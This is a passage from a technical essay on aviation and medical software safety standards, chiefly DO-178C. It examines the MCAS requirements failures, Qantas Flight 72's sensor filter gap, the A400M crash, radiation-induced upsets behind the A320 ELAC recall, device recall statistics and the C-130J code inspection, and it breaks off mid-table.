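Suppose the software team was required to make the program move the stabiliser nose-down by the amount in the table when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is above the threshold. The program can pass its reviews and tests and achieve full MC/DC, as could the anti-ice valve code whose requirement did not cover a leaking duct. When the redesign adds larger numbers to the table, the team records the change and repeats the tests, and the program passes again.

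DO-178C's rule on derived requirements would not have helped, because the 2.5 degrees came from the engineers responsible for the aircraft's handling, not the software developers. Robustness tests with abnormal inputs might have included a reading that no real flight could produce, but a reading 20 degrees too high can look like a genuine high angle of attack. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS could do that only if a requirement specified how to recognise faulty data, for instance by comparing the two sensors.

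A correct severity rating would have forced Boeing to change the system's design. It would also have raised the software level if the software was not already at Level A, but the extra testing would have confirmed the same behaviour.

Another piece of MAX software, the AOA DISAGREE alert, seems not to have done what Boeing intended. It should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. KNKT found that this did not match the system description used for certification, and that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. Checking software against its system requirements is meant to catch this kind of error. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have led mechanics to the badly calibrated sensor before the Lion Air aircraft's last flight.

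### Did MCAS meet its requirements?

Daniels and Tudor wrote in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that the MCAS software "implemented its requirements correctly". The House committee concluded that MCAS "did not meet its own design requirements". They were talking about different levels of requirement:

| Level | Requirement | Met in the accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the aircraft | MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, or interact with the piloting in an objectionable way | No |
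| Behaviour of MCAS | When the angle-of-attack reading is too high, move the stabiliser nose-down, and repeat after five seconds if it stays high | Yes |

The flight recorders support Daniels and Tudor. MCAS first activated for ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, close to the time it needs to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. On both flights, it started again about five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming, as Boeing had designed it to. The committee was also right. A Boeing executive testified that when the crews did not trim as the company had assumed they would, MCAS put the aircraft into a dive they could not recover from.

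The error was therefore in the step from the upper requirements to the lower ones. MCAS could satisfy the upper requirements if the sensor worked or the pilots responded quickly, but Boeing did not adequately check what would happen if the sensor failed and the pilots responded slowly. Boeing's records made such a gap hard to see. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing could not trace all its requirements and kept its assumptions separately from them. Some notes in the requirements database read like requirements, but nobody had marked them for verification.

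Daniels and Tudor recommend writing requirements in formal languages, with tools that can check whether they are complete and consistent. Such checks might have exposed the conflict if the analysis had included the upper requirements, a false sensor reading and a pilot who was slow to respond. But the lower requirement was consistent on its own, and a tool can't check for a failure that nobody has thought of.

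Boeing fixed MCAS by changing what it required of the software. The new version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column.

### Braking logic at Warsaw and São Paulo

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, faster than usual and with a tailwind. Its thrust reversers and its spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to help slow the aircraft, must not open fully in flight, so the software was specified to hold them back until it detected a landing. The reversers could open only with weight on both main landing gear legs, and the spoilers could open fully only with that or fast-spinning wheels. The aircraft touched down on its right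 leg, and the left followed about nine seconds later. The wheels did not spin fast enough on the wet runway to release the spoilers sooner. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died.

On 17 July 2007, a TAM Airlines A320 with one thrust reverser out of service landed at Congonhas airport in São Paulo. According to the flight recorder, one engine's thrust lever moved to reverse but the other stayed in the climb position. The spoilers would open only if both levers were at idle or in reverse, a sensible precaution in case the crew wanted to take off again. The spoilers therefore stayed shut, the automatic brakes that depended on them did not operate, and the engine still set to climb kept pushing the aircraft forwards. The accident killed 199 people, including 12 on the ground. Brazilian investigators could not rule out a fault in the lever system,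 but thought it more likely that a pilot had left the lever in the wrong place.

In both cases, the software followed a rule for recognising a landing, and the actual landing did not meet it. Better testing against the rule would have confirmed that the spoilers should stay shut. The weather and the crews' actions also contributed, so a flawed requirement was not the only cause of either accident. Loosening the rule would have carried its own risk, because spoilers that open too readily can open in flight and cause a crash.

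### Reforms since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019, including better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond. Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and explain how it can fail. The act directs the FAA to require a safety assessment of every significant design change to an existing aircraft type, and an update after each further significant change. The assessment must use realistic pilot response times, and manufacturers must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. The act also limits the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about pilots.

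These provisions address the failures in the MCAS approval more directly than any other reform. They would have required Boeing to disclose what MCAS could do and given the FAA a right to the assumptions in Boeing's internal documents. But an assessment has to be updated only if the FAA decides that a change is significant. Boeing's engineers believed that extending MCAS to low speed was less critical than what they had already analysed, and an FAA engineer who heard only their account might have agreed.

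The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments grew out of proposals that a working group made in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to adopt them, and complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance" in the meantime. The regulation now states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, a requirement that previously appeared in guidance. The rule also sets stricter limits on latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong.

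The new rule would not necessarily have stopped MCAS. The ban on single failures applies only to conditions the manufacturer has rated catastrophic, and Boeing rated the MCAS failure "major". AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Indonesian finding that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A manufacturer that makes the same mistake today could still avoid the strictest parts of the rule.

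SAE International's revised guidelines come closer to addressing that problem. ARP4754B ties the development of aircraft systems more closely to safety assessment. Its companion, ARP4761A, adds a method for tracing how the effects of one failure spread through other systems. An analyst who applies the method to a false angle-of-attack reading should find that it can trigger the stick shaker, the airspeed and altitude warnings, and MCAS at the same time, a combination that Boeing's simulator sessions did not include.

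But Boeing had already agreed to follow the previous edition, ARP4754A, on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many cases where Boeing's process did not meet that edition's objectives, partly because Boeing applied them only to the parts of the aircraft it had changed.

These reforms make it more likely that someone will find a dangerous requirement before the software team receives it. But none of them makes the software team responsible for looking for one, so that gap in DO-178C remains.

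### An organisational failure?

Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects that accounts such as Daniels and Tudor's leave out the organisational causes. On this view, senior people made poor decisions long before the accidents, the effects stayed hidden until a sensor failed, and better ways of writing requirements treat only a symptom.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training, which gave its staff a reason to play down anything new. The executive in charge of the MAX's engineering told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's aircraft programmes, while the Boeing organisation to which it delegated approvals had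 about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on those employees, and company procedures that discouraged them from speaking directly to the FAA.

The strongest evidence that Boeing did not need a new method of analysis to discover these dangers is that its engineers had already asked about them. In December 2015, an engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2012, another had asked whether to rate a runaway stabiliser as catastrophic, in case some pilots were too slow to recognise it. Boeing failed to take the answers to these questions seriously.

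The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, often in harsh language, but the international panel reached similar conclusions about oversight and communication. The case for a purely organisational explanation is weaker. At a meeting in June 2016, Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed false sensor readings and decided that there was "no need to redesign". They expected other systems to react to the failure as well, and thought the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. A company under less commercial pressure could have made the same technical misjudgement. A healthier organisation would have had more chances to correct it, particularly if the FAA's specialists had seen the reasoning. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

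Besides its changes to safety analysis, the 2020 act called for manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA made these systems mandatory in 2024. In February that year, an expert panel set up under the act reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture.

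## Aircraft upsets from faulty data, software changes and radiation

Comparing several angle-of-attack sensors, instead of relying on one as MCAS did, does not always prevent an upset. The Airbus A330 compared three, but in 2008 one pitched nose-down because false readings arrived in a pattern that the software's filter could not handle. In 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed after its engine computers apparently lost data they needed. In 2025, Airbus told airlines to remove a new version of the A320's flight control software because radiation could corrupt its data. These events raise the question of how far DO-178C covers the data that software receives, the way people install it and the hardware it runs on, as well as the code itself.

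### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the trouble began in one of the aircraft's three air data units. These units measure airspeed, altitude and angle of attack and send the results to the flight control computers. Unit 1 started sending brief false values, or spikes, among the correct ones and marked them as valid.

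For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so one wrong value had no effect. Angle of attack needed different treatment because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two right-hand sensors could both be wrong and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and made two checks 25 times a second:

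- If a sensor differed too much from the middle value for more than one second, the computers ignored its unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing the sensors. A second spike at exactly that moment could get through. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with this sequence:

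| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | False | Kept using 2.3°, the last good average |
| Before 1 second | Correct again | Did not reject the unit, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 seconds | False again, at 50.6° | Accepted the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
| Until about 1.6 seconds | Still false | Commanded the nose down, as if the aircraft were close to a stall |

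Two mechanisms that respond to a high angle of attack combined to move the elevators by 10 degrees, close to the most the mechanisms could command. The captain's control stick had no effect for nearly two seconds.

The filter stopped almost all the other spikes on that flight. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The airline's engineers tested the unit afterwards, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service.

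### Why the safety assessment missed the gap

Airbus originally gave the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, the same filter as the A320. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the unit that was right. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this and added the 1.2-second period. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could use an old value during rapid manoeuvres, so it made the computers take a fresh reading before starting another such period, a reasonable precaution that created the gap.

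In its safety assessment of the new filter, Airbus identified the right danger, a false high reading that causes a nose-down command the crew cannot counteract. It rated this "hazardous", the second-worst severity category. But it identified only one cause, a simultaneous failure of two air data units, and calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

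The ATSB could not establish exactly why Airbus reached this conclusion, but several things made the mistake easier to make. The air data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail. Airbus knew spikes occurred but had seen few or none on any one flight. Its tests of the redesign covered the problem from the 1991 flight and repeated older tests. Testers were unlikely to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem.

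The investigators thought that Airbus could probably have found the gap by systematically examining all types of input in each of the filter's modes, especially during changes between modes. They found no sign that anyone had formally recorded Airbus's assumption that no fault in a single unit could defeat the filter, and they doubted that recording it would have led to more analysis. That may be too pessimistic, because the assumption is precise enough for an engineer to try to prove mathematically, and the proof would fail at the second spike.

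The flawed filter even met the regulators' numerical target. Aircraft of these two types had flown about 28 million hours with one such event:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The limit for a hazardous failure condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Airbus had set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹, which the filter almost certainly did not meet, because at that rate there would have been only about a 3% chance of seeing an event in 28 million hours.

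Airbus had developed the software to the strictest level of DO-178A, the edition then in force. As with MCAS, the program did what its requirements specified. DO-178A warned that its methods might not be sufficient for systems such as full-authority fly-by-wire, in which computers control the aircraft's flight path. DO-178B, published in 1992, told developers to work out how incoming data could fail and to include those failures in their robustness tests, but did not suggest which failures to consider. A conscientious tester might have tried a sudden jump, a steady drift and a single spike, all of which the filter handled correctly.

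After the accident, Airbus removed the 1.2-second period and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping. It also reviewed how the software handled other measurements and found further weaknesses that mattered only if one of the three units was already out of use.

### Missing engine data on the A400M

On 9 May 2015, an A400M crashed near Seville during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six crew. The full Spanish accident report is confidential, so few official details are public. Airbus released a preliminary finding that three of the four engines froze at one power setting after lift-off and did not respond to the crew, Airforce Technology reported. Airbus had already told operators on 19 May to check their engine control units, according to Engineering News' *A400M crash*. But it did not explain what kind of problem had frozen the engines, according to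 *Airbus says three engines froze on crashed A400M* (Hepher and Altmeyer, 2015). An Airbus executive spoke of "a serious final assembly quality problem", DW reported, while the division that built the aircraft said it was too early to draw conclusions.

The remaining details come from news reports based on unnamed sources and leaked documents. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* identified the missing data as "torque calibration parameters", a set of numbers unique to each engine that its computer needs to work. Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, drew on extracts from the confidential report. By this account, Airbus workers tried to install the engine software, but the installation failed and wiped the data for three engines. The next attempt installed the software but did not restore the data.

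Hepher's sources said that the three engines then froze at maximum power in flight. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced thrust. All three engines dropped to idle and stayed there, which left only one engine working.

The pilots were first warned only at 400 feet above the ground, according to a safety document seen by Reuters and described in a news report quoted in the forum thread *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*. The engine makers had reportedly told Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The Spanish investigators judged the response inadequate, although the 2014 warning was about human error rather than a technical failure like the one in Seville.

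DO-178C's rules for parameter data, which require verifying a data file's structure and values, would probably not have prevented this. The rules were new in 2011, so they may not have applied to these engines. Even if they had, each calibration file could have been correct when it left the engine-maker, because the reported problem was that the files were no longer in the computers. DO-178C's objective of controlling how software is loaded onto the aircraft is more relevant. Checking after installation that both the program and its data were present would have caught the problem on the ground.

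Someone has to be clearly responsible for such a check. Hepher reported that Airbus and the engine-makers' consortium, Europrop, disagreed about who should have installed the software. The A400M is a military aircraft with civil certification, so Europrop claimed authority under civil rules and Airbus under military ones. Spanish officials sided with Airbus.

Requiring the engine computers to refuse to start an engine without its calibration data could also have helped, because the aircraft would have stayed on the ground. Holding power steady may be reasonable when one engine loses data in flight, because the others still work. But the same installation fault had affected three engines, so having four gave little protection. Airbus said the computers' design did not meet the specifications it had set, but Europrop denied this.

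### How radiation changes a bit

High-energy particles from space strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. A neutron that hits a computer chip can release enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. This error, called a single event upset, usually leaves the chip undamaged, but the computer now has a wrong number or instruction even if the program has no mistakes.

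At 40,000 feet, neutrons are about 300 times as common as on the ground, and roughly 5,600 pass through each square centimetre every hour. Solar flares can increase this number, in very rare cases by a factor of several hundred near the poles, but upsets also happen without them. The ATSB cites studies from the 1990s that imply one upset every 100 to 10,000 flight hours in about half a megabyte of memory. If 6,000 aircraft each had that much memory and flew ten hours a day, they would have between 6 and 600 upsets a day. Most would do no harm, because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it or another system filters it out.

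A radiation-induced upset may have started the data spikes on Qantas Flight 72. The investigators judged every other trigger they examined to be unlikely, but they did not have enough evidence to confirm this one. The unit's processor had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and the investigators never found out exactly how. They knew of only three such failures in 128 million hours of use, and two occurred in the same unit. Random particle strikes would rarely produce that pattern unless the unit had an unusually sensitive chip.

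Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes defences in the hardware, the system's design and the software. Each has its limits:

| Defence | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation-hardened chips | They resist the effects of particles | Too large, heavy, slow and power-hungry for airliners |
| Error-correcting memory | Extra bits reveal and repair a changed bit | Does not protect data inside the processor |
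| Redundant channels | Three computers do the same calculation and outvote a wrong result | Protects only the results they compare |
| Protected data | The program keeps several copies of critical values | Protects only the values that developers identified as critical |

Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the A380's landing gear software. His team identified the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one of them with every bit inverted. If an upset changed one copy, the program could restore it from the other two.

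DO-248C, the companion document to DO-178C, lists more than twenty such techniques, including checksums, repeated calculations and range checks. No DO-178C objective requires a team to use any of them unless the system engineers have assigned that protection to software. EASA published guidance in 2018 on how applicants should consider radiation, so the danger was well known before the A320 event.

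### JetBlue Flight 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), which reproduces the US investigators' text. According to the French accident agency's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the movement lasted four to five seconds, and the aircraft was probably switching at the time between its elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

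Airbus traced the problem to ELAC B computers running a recent software version, standard L104. In a message to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus described a "vulnerability" to solar flares in this combination. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The fix was to return to the previous software standard, L103+.

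About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) cited unnamed sources as saying that most needed only a quick update from the cockpit, but that about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware. Airbus later said fewer than 100 still needed work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

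The NTSB has been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. It calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor", and its investigation was still open in August 2026. Investigators also sent components other than the ELACs to their manufacturers for testing.

Satellite data cast doubt on whether a solar flare was involved. Airbus's public statement referred to "intense solar radiation", but the newsletter Aviation's Week in Charts (2025) found that satellites had measured unusually little of it on 30 October and in the week before. Its writer, an aviation analyst, knew of no aircraft upsets on 12 November, when a strong radiation storm reached the Earth, but admits to being new to radiation data. Even if the analysis is right, it doesn't rule out a single event upset, since ordinary background neutrons can cause one. If they did, L104 would be more worrying, because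 aircraft meet them on every flight.

Airbus has not published what L104 changed. Three days after the recall began, Daniels guessed in a mailing-list post, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), that the developers had added a new function and failed to protect its critical data. In a 2026 article, he wrote that he also suspected the other channels did not cross-check the new function. This would explain why going back to L103+ solved the problem, but nobody outside the investigation can check it. Thales, which makes the ELAC, reportedly told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

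If the guess is right, L104 could have passed every test that DO-178C requires and achieved full MC/DC. Those tests would expose missing protection only if the requirements included the new function surviving corrupted data and testers corrupted the data on purpose. Bombarding the computer with particles in a laboratory can help, but the ATSB warns that no practical amount of such testing will reveal every harmful effect.

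### Changing software that already worked

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist on the same mailing list, found the A320 case astonishing because "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The A330's filter has a similar history. The original A320 filter had no 1.2-second period, so the spikes on the Qantas flight would not have significantly affected it.

After a change, developers normally rerun old tests to check that they have not broken anything. This works only for behaviour that somebody thought to test. An older design can make a danger harmless without anyone noticing, so no requirement or test covers it. Airbus had no reason to test spikes 1.2 seconds apart until it added a 1.2-second period. Likewise, if the older ELAC software cross-checked everything important, its tests may never have covered a function without a cross-check.

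Developers therefore need to ask which faults the old design tolerated and whether the new one still does. This is more practical for a small change than for a whole flight control system, a point the ATSB also made about examining every kind of input to the A330's filter. Regulators are unlikely to do this for them. EASA told the investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at a change like the one in 1991 unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

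The A400M accident shows that even installing software can be a dangerous change. If the news reports are right, the aircraft took off with a combination of program and data that nobody had intended or tested.

DO-178C's configuration control rules were more useful once the A320 problem was known. Because developers must archive old versions, airlines could reinstall L103+ without waiting for Airbus to write and verify a correction. L103+ also had more experience in service than a new version can have when it first enters the fleet.

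## Service records, recalls and inspections of certified code

Finding out how often dangerous faults get past the standards requires looking at many systems together. The available evidence includes decades of flights, medical regulators' recall databases, and an unusually large inspection of one aircraft's code that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned in the 1990s.

### What the aviation record covers

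The usual claim about DO-178 is narrower than it sounds. In the careful form that Daniels and Tudor give it, nobody has ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to a failure of software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C to implement its requirements correctly. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair.) They wrote this in 2022, when about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. Each part of the wording excludes something:

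| Part of the claim | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Hull loss | Accidents that injure people but spare the aircraft, such as the Qantas upset in 2008 |
| In passenger service | Test, cargo and military flights, such as the A400M crash |
| Ascribed | Accidents whose cause investigators never established |
| Developed to DO-178B or DO-178C | Software approved under earlier editions, such as the A330's angle-of-attack filter |
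| To implement its requirements correctly | Accidents caused by bad requirements, such as the 737 MAX crashes |

The last exclusion matters most. It is partly fair, because DO-178C leaves the system requirements to other engineers. But Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and he particularly suspects the step from system requirements to software requirements, which DO-178C does cover. A mistake in that step would be a failure of the DO-178 process, yet someone defending the record could still argue that the program implemented its software requirements correctly.

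*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) claimed more broadly that nobody had ascribed such an accident to software failure. Since the 737 MAX crashes, that is true only if MCAS's role in them doesn't count as a software failure.

The narrower claim still seemed to hold in August 2026, although one major investigation was unfinished. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died. Investigators found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel control switch, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). *Air India Crash* (2026) reported that the thrust control module was still under examination in late July and that the government said the final report was in its last stages. The full report was still not out in early August, according to *Indien* (2026), from the German news site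 aero.de.

### Why the record might be good

Rushby gives DO-178B some of the credit, because its rules draw on long experience and companies apply them diligently. He also credits the way the industry works. Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and later standards reflect what they find. New generations of aircraft appear only every 10 or 20 years, which gives slow-moving standards committees time to keep up. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most of them are experienced and have a culture of safety, so they probably follow the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. Boeing and Airbus have also traditionally worked closely with their suppliers.

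Pilots also deserve some credit for aviation's safety record. In 2005, a faulty air data unit upset a Boeing 777 near Perth, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

Rushby makes a rough estimate of how much DO-178B itself contributes. The software involved in several known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so he thinks the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft extensively, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby supposes that this testing alone would keep the failure probability of an imperfect program below one in a thousand. Using his formula for possible perfection, he then gets:

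10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³

On these figures, a Level A program would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, far higher than the one in a billion that the absence of crashes might suggest. Rushby acknowledges that the calculation ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand. Even so, one in 10,000 looks too optimistic, because the methods have missed several flawed programs, unless aviation has produced tens of thousands of comparable ones.

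Rushby concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the approach works, or why. This makes the approach risky to change. For example, MC/DC requires thorough testing, but because the tests come from the requirements, it also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement covers. A company could replace MC/DC with an equally thorough kind of testing and lose both benefits without noticing. Daniels gives a similar warning about dropping objectives to save money.

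Rushby was concerned that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety work and supervising them less closely. If experience and supervision account for much of certified software's good safety record, complying with DO-178C will not be enough to preserve it.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medicine's record is not as clean as aviation's, but its recalls provide more information about ordinary software faults. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn analysed 342 software-related recalls in the United States from 1983 to 1997. None of the failures had caused a death or injury. They classified the faults and considered how developers could have prevented or detected them. Logic errors were the most common. In nearly all of the 109 cases with enough detail, testing every pair of input conditions could have revealed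 the fault, so most of these faults did not require an unusual combination of events.

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of the 242, the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing software already on the market. This supports giving maintenance its own process, as IEC 62304 does.

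Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (2013), examined the descriptions of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. They classed 1,210 (about 23%) as computer-related. Software caused 778 of these, and the rest involved hardware, batteries and other parts. Software accounted for about 15% of all recalls, roughly twice the FDA's earlier figure. The increase doesn't show that software was getting worse, because far more devices contained it by then.

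From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. The agency responded in 2010 with an initiative to make the pumps safer, and identified software defects as one of the most common problems. Some pumps registered a single key press as several, which could turn a rate of 10 into 100. Many of these pumps were probably designed before IEC 62304 appeared in 2006, so their faults are weak evidence about the standard.

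*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA with the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause, though a recall of an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with its AI.

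None of these studies compares manufacturers that followed IEC 62304 with manufacturers that didn't. Recall counts would be a poor basis for that comparison, because a manufacturer that investigates complaints carefully may recall more products than a careless one. A single recall can cover a handful of devices or, as with Tandem's insulin pump app, tens of thousands of copies. The counts also leave out how often people used the products without trouble, and any fault that nobody has recognised, as happened for months in Panama.

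Inspecting the code can reveal faults before anyone is hurt. *Static Analysis*, a trade article, reports that the FDA's device centre inspected the code of one medical device with CodeSonar, a commercial analysis tool, and found more than 100 defects underlying critical functions in 210 person-hours. The article reads like an advertisement for the tool, and one device isn't enough to establish what is typical.

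### The C-130J inspection

The best-known inspection of aircraft code was of the Lockheed C-130J, a transport aircraft that needed both civil and military certification. The UK Ministry of Defence ordered the aircraft and wanted an independent static analysis of its software, which examines code without running it. Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ published results in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003), an article in the magazine *CrossTalk*. He did not name the aircraft, but Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, identified it in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Lusty, 2014).

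German gives anomaly rates for each programming language. These are some of them:

| Language | Worst program, anomalies per 1,000 lines | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5, generated automatically |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8, generated automatically |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that is easier to analyse | Not given | 4 | Not given |

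About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German gives no total, but he estimates that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. At the average rate for Ada, that much code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them relevant to safety.

German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. Since only Level A required MC/DC, he took this as evidence that even very extensive testing leaves faults that static analysis can find. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run and which structural coverage analysis is supposed to expose.

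An earlier and more alarming account, Amey's *Correctness By Construction* (2002), describes the code as already cleared to Level A when analysts found significant errors that could have affected safety. Amey worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK tools. The company's brochure, *SPARK*, also places the analysis after certification.

Amey reports that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of ordinary Ada, and Ada a tenth of the errors of C. German's averages show smaller differences, with SPARK at about a sixth of Ada's error rate and Ada anywhere from about a seventh of C's rate to almost the same. Amey and German may have counted different things, but the tenfold figures aren't settled.

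### Had the code been approved?

In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) disputes the whole basis of German's conclusions about DO-178B. Daniels says that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the teams analysed it in about 1996, and that the teams counted everything from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents.

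The approval process kept the worst program in German's article off the aircraft. German analysed this program himself and found 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. He later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write it. The engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected the program, and another company supplied a replacement.

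Amey and Daniels both have an interest in the answer, since Amey's company sold an alternative to heavy testing and Daniels helped write DO-178C. Two firms shared the analysis. Daniels worked for Lloyd's Register, while Amey attributes his findings to the other firm, Aerosystems, which might have examined some code at a later stage. Granville and Harrison (1998) described the assessment shortly before the UK received its aircraft, which is consistent with an early start but doesn't show how much of the code was finished. Daniels accepts that some of the code might have been fully verified. His account is more convincing overall, because he took part in the work and gives details that the others don't.

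If he is right, the comparison between Levels A and B shows very little, because an analyst can't measure the benefit of MC/DC testing in programs that haven't yet undergone it. Even in finished code, a large difference would be surprising, because by Rushby's count DO-178B had only one more objective at Level A than at Level B. A comparison with Level D would be far more informative, but the teams examined only Level A and Level B software to save money.

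The language comparison is more credible, and Daniels accepts its general direction. But there was only one SPARK program, and in a message from the same discussion, quoted by Hills (2019), Mike Ellims asked whether its programmers were simply better. Lusty checked a later release of that program in about 2009 and found no functional defects, although the work was very laborious.

Static analysis is still worth doing on approved software. Adelard's *Looking for needles in haystacks*, a presentation on certified systems outside aviation, points out that a fault that appears once in a million hours would show up about once a century on a single system. Testing would probably miss a fault that rare.

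### How to test a standard

In a controlled comparison, similar teams would build similar software with and without a standard, and researchers would count the dangerous faults left in each program. Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence of any kind that such standards work overall. NASA once set out to produce realistic failure data by developing three versions of a guidance and control program, called Mercury, Earth and Pluto. According to *An evaluation of a DO-178A software development process*, all three were to follow DO-178A, so they could not show what developers would have achieved without it.

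Graydon and Holloway don't propose a single decisive study. Drawing on a workshop they organised in 2014, they compare four approaches:

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
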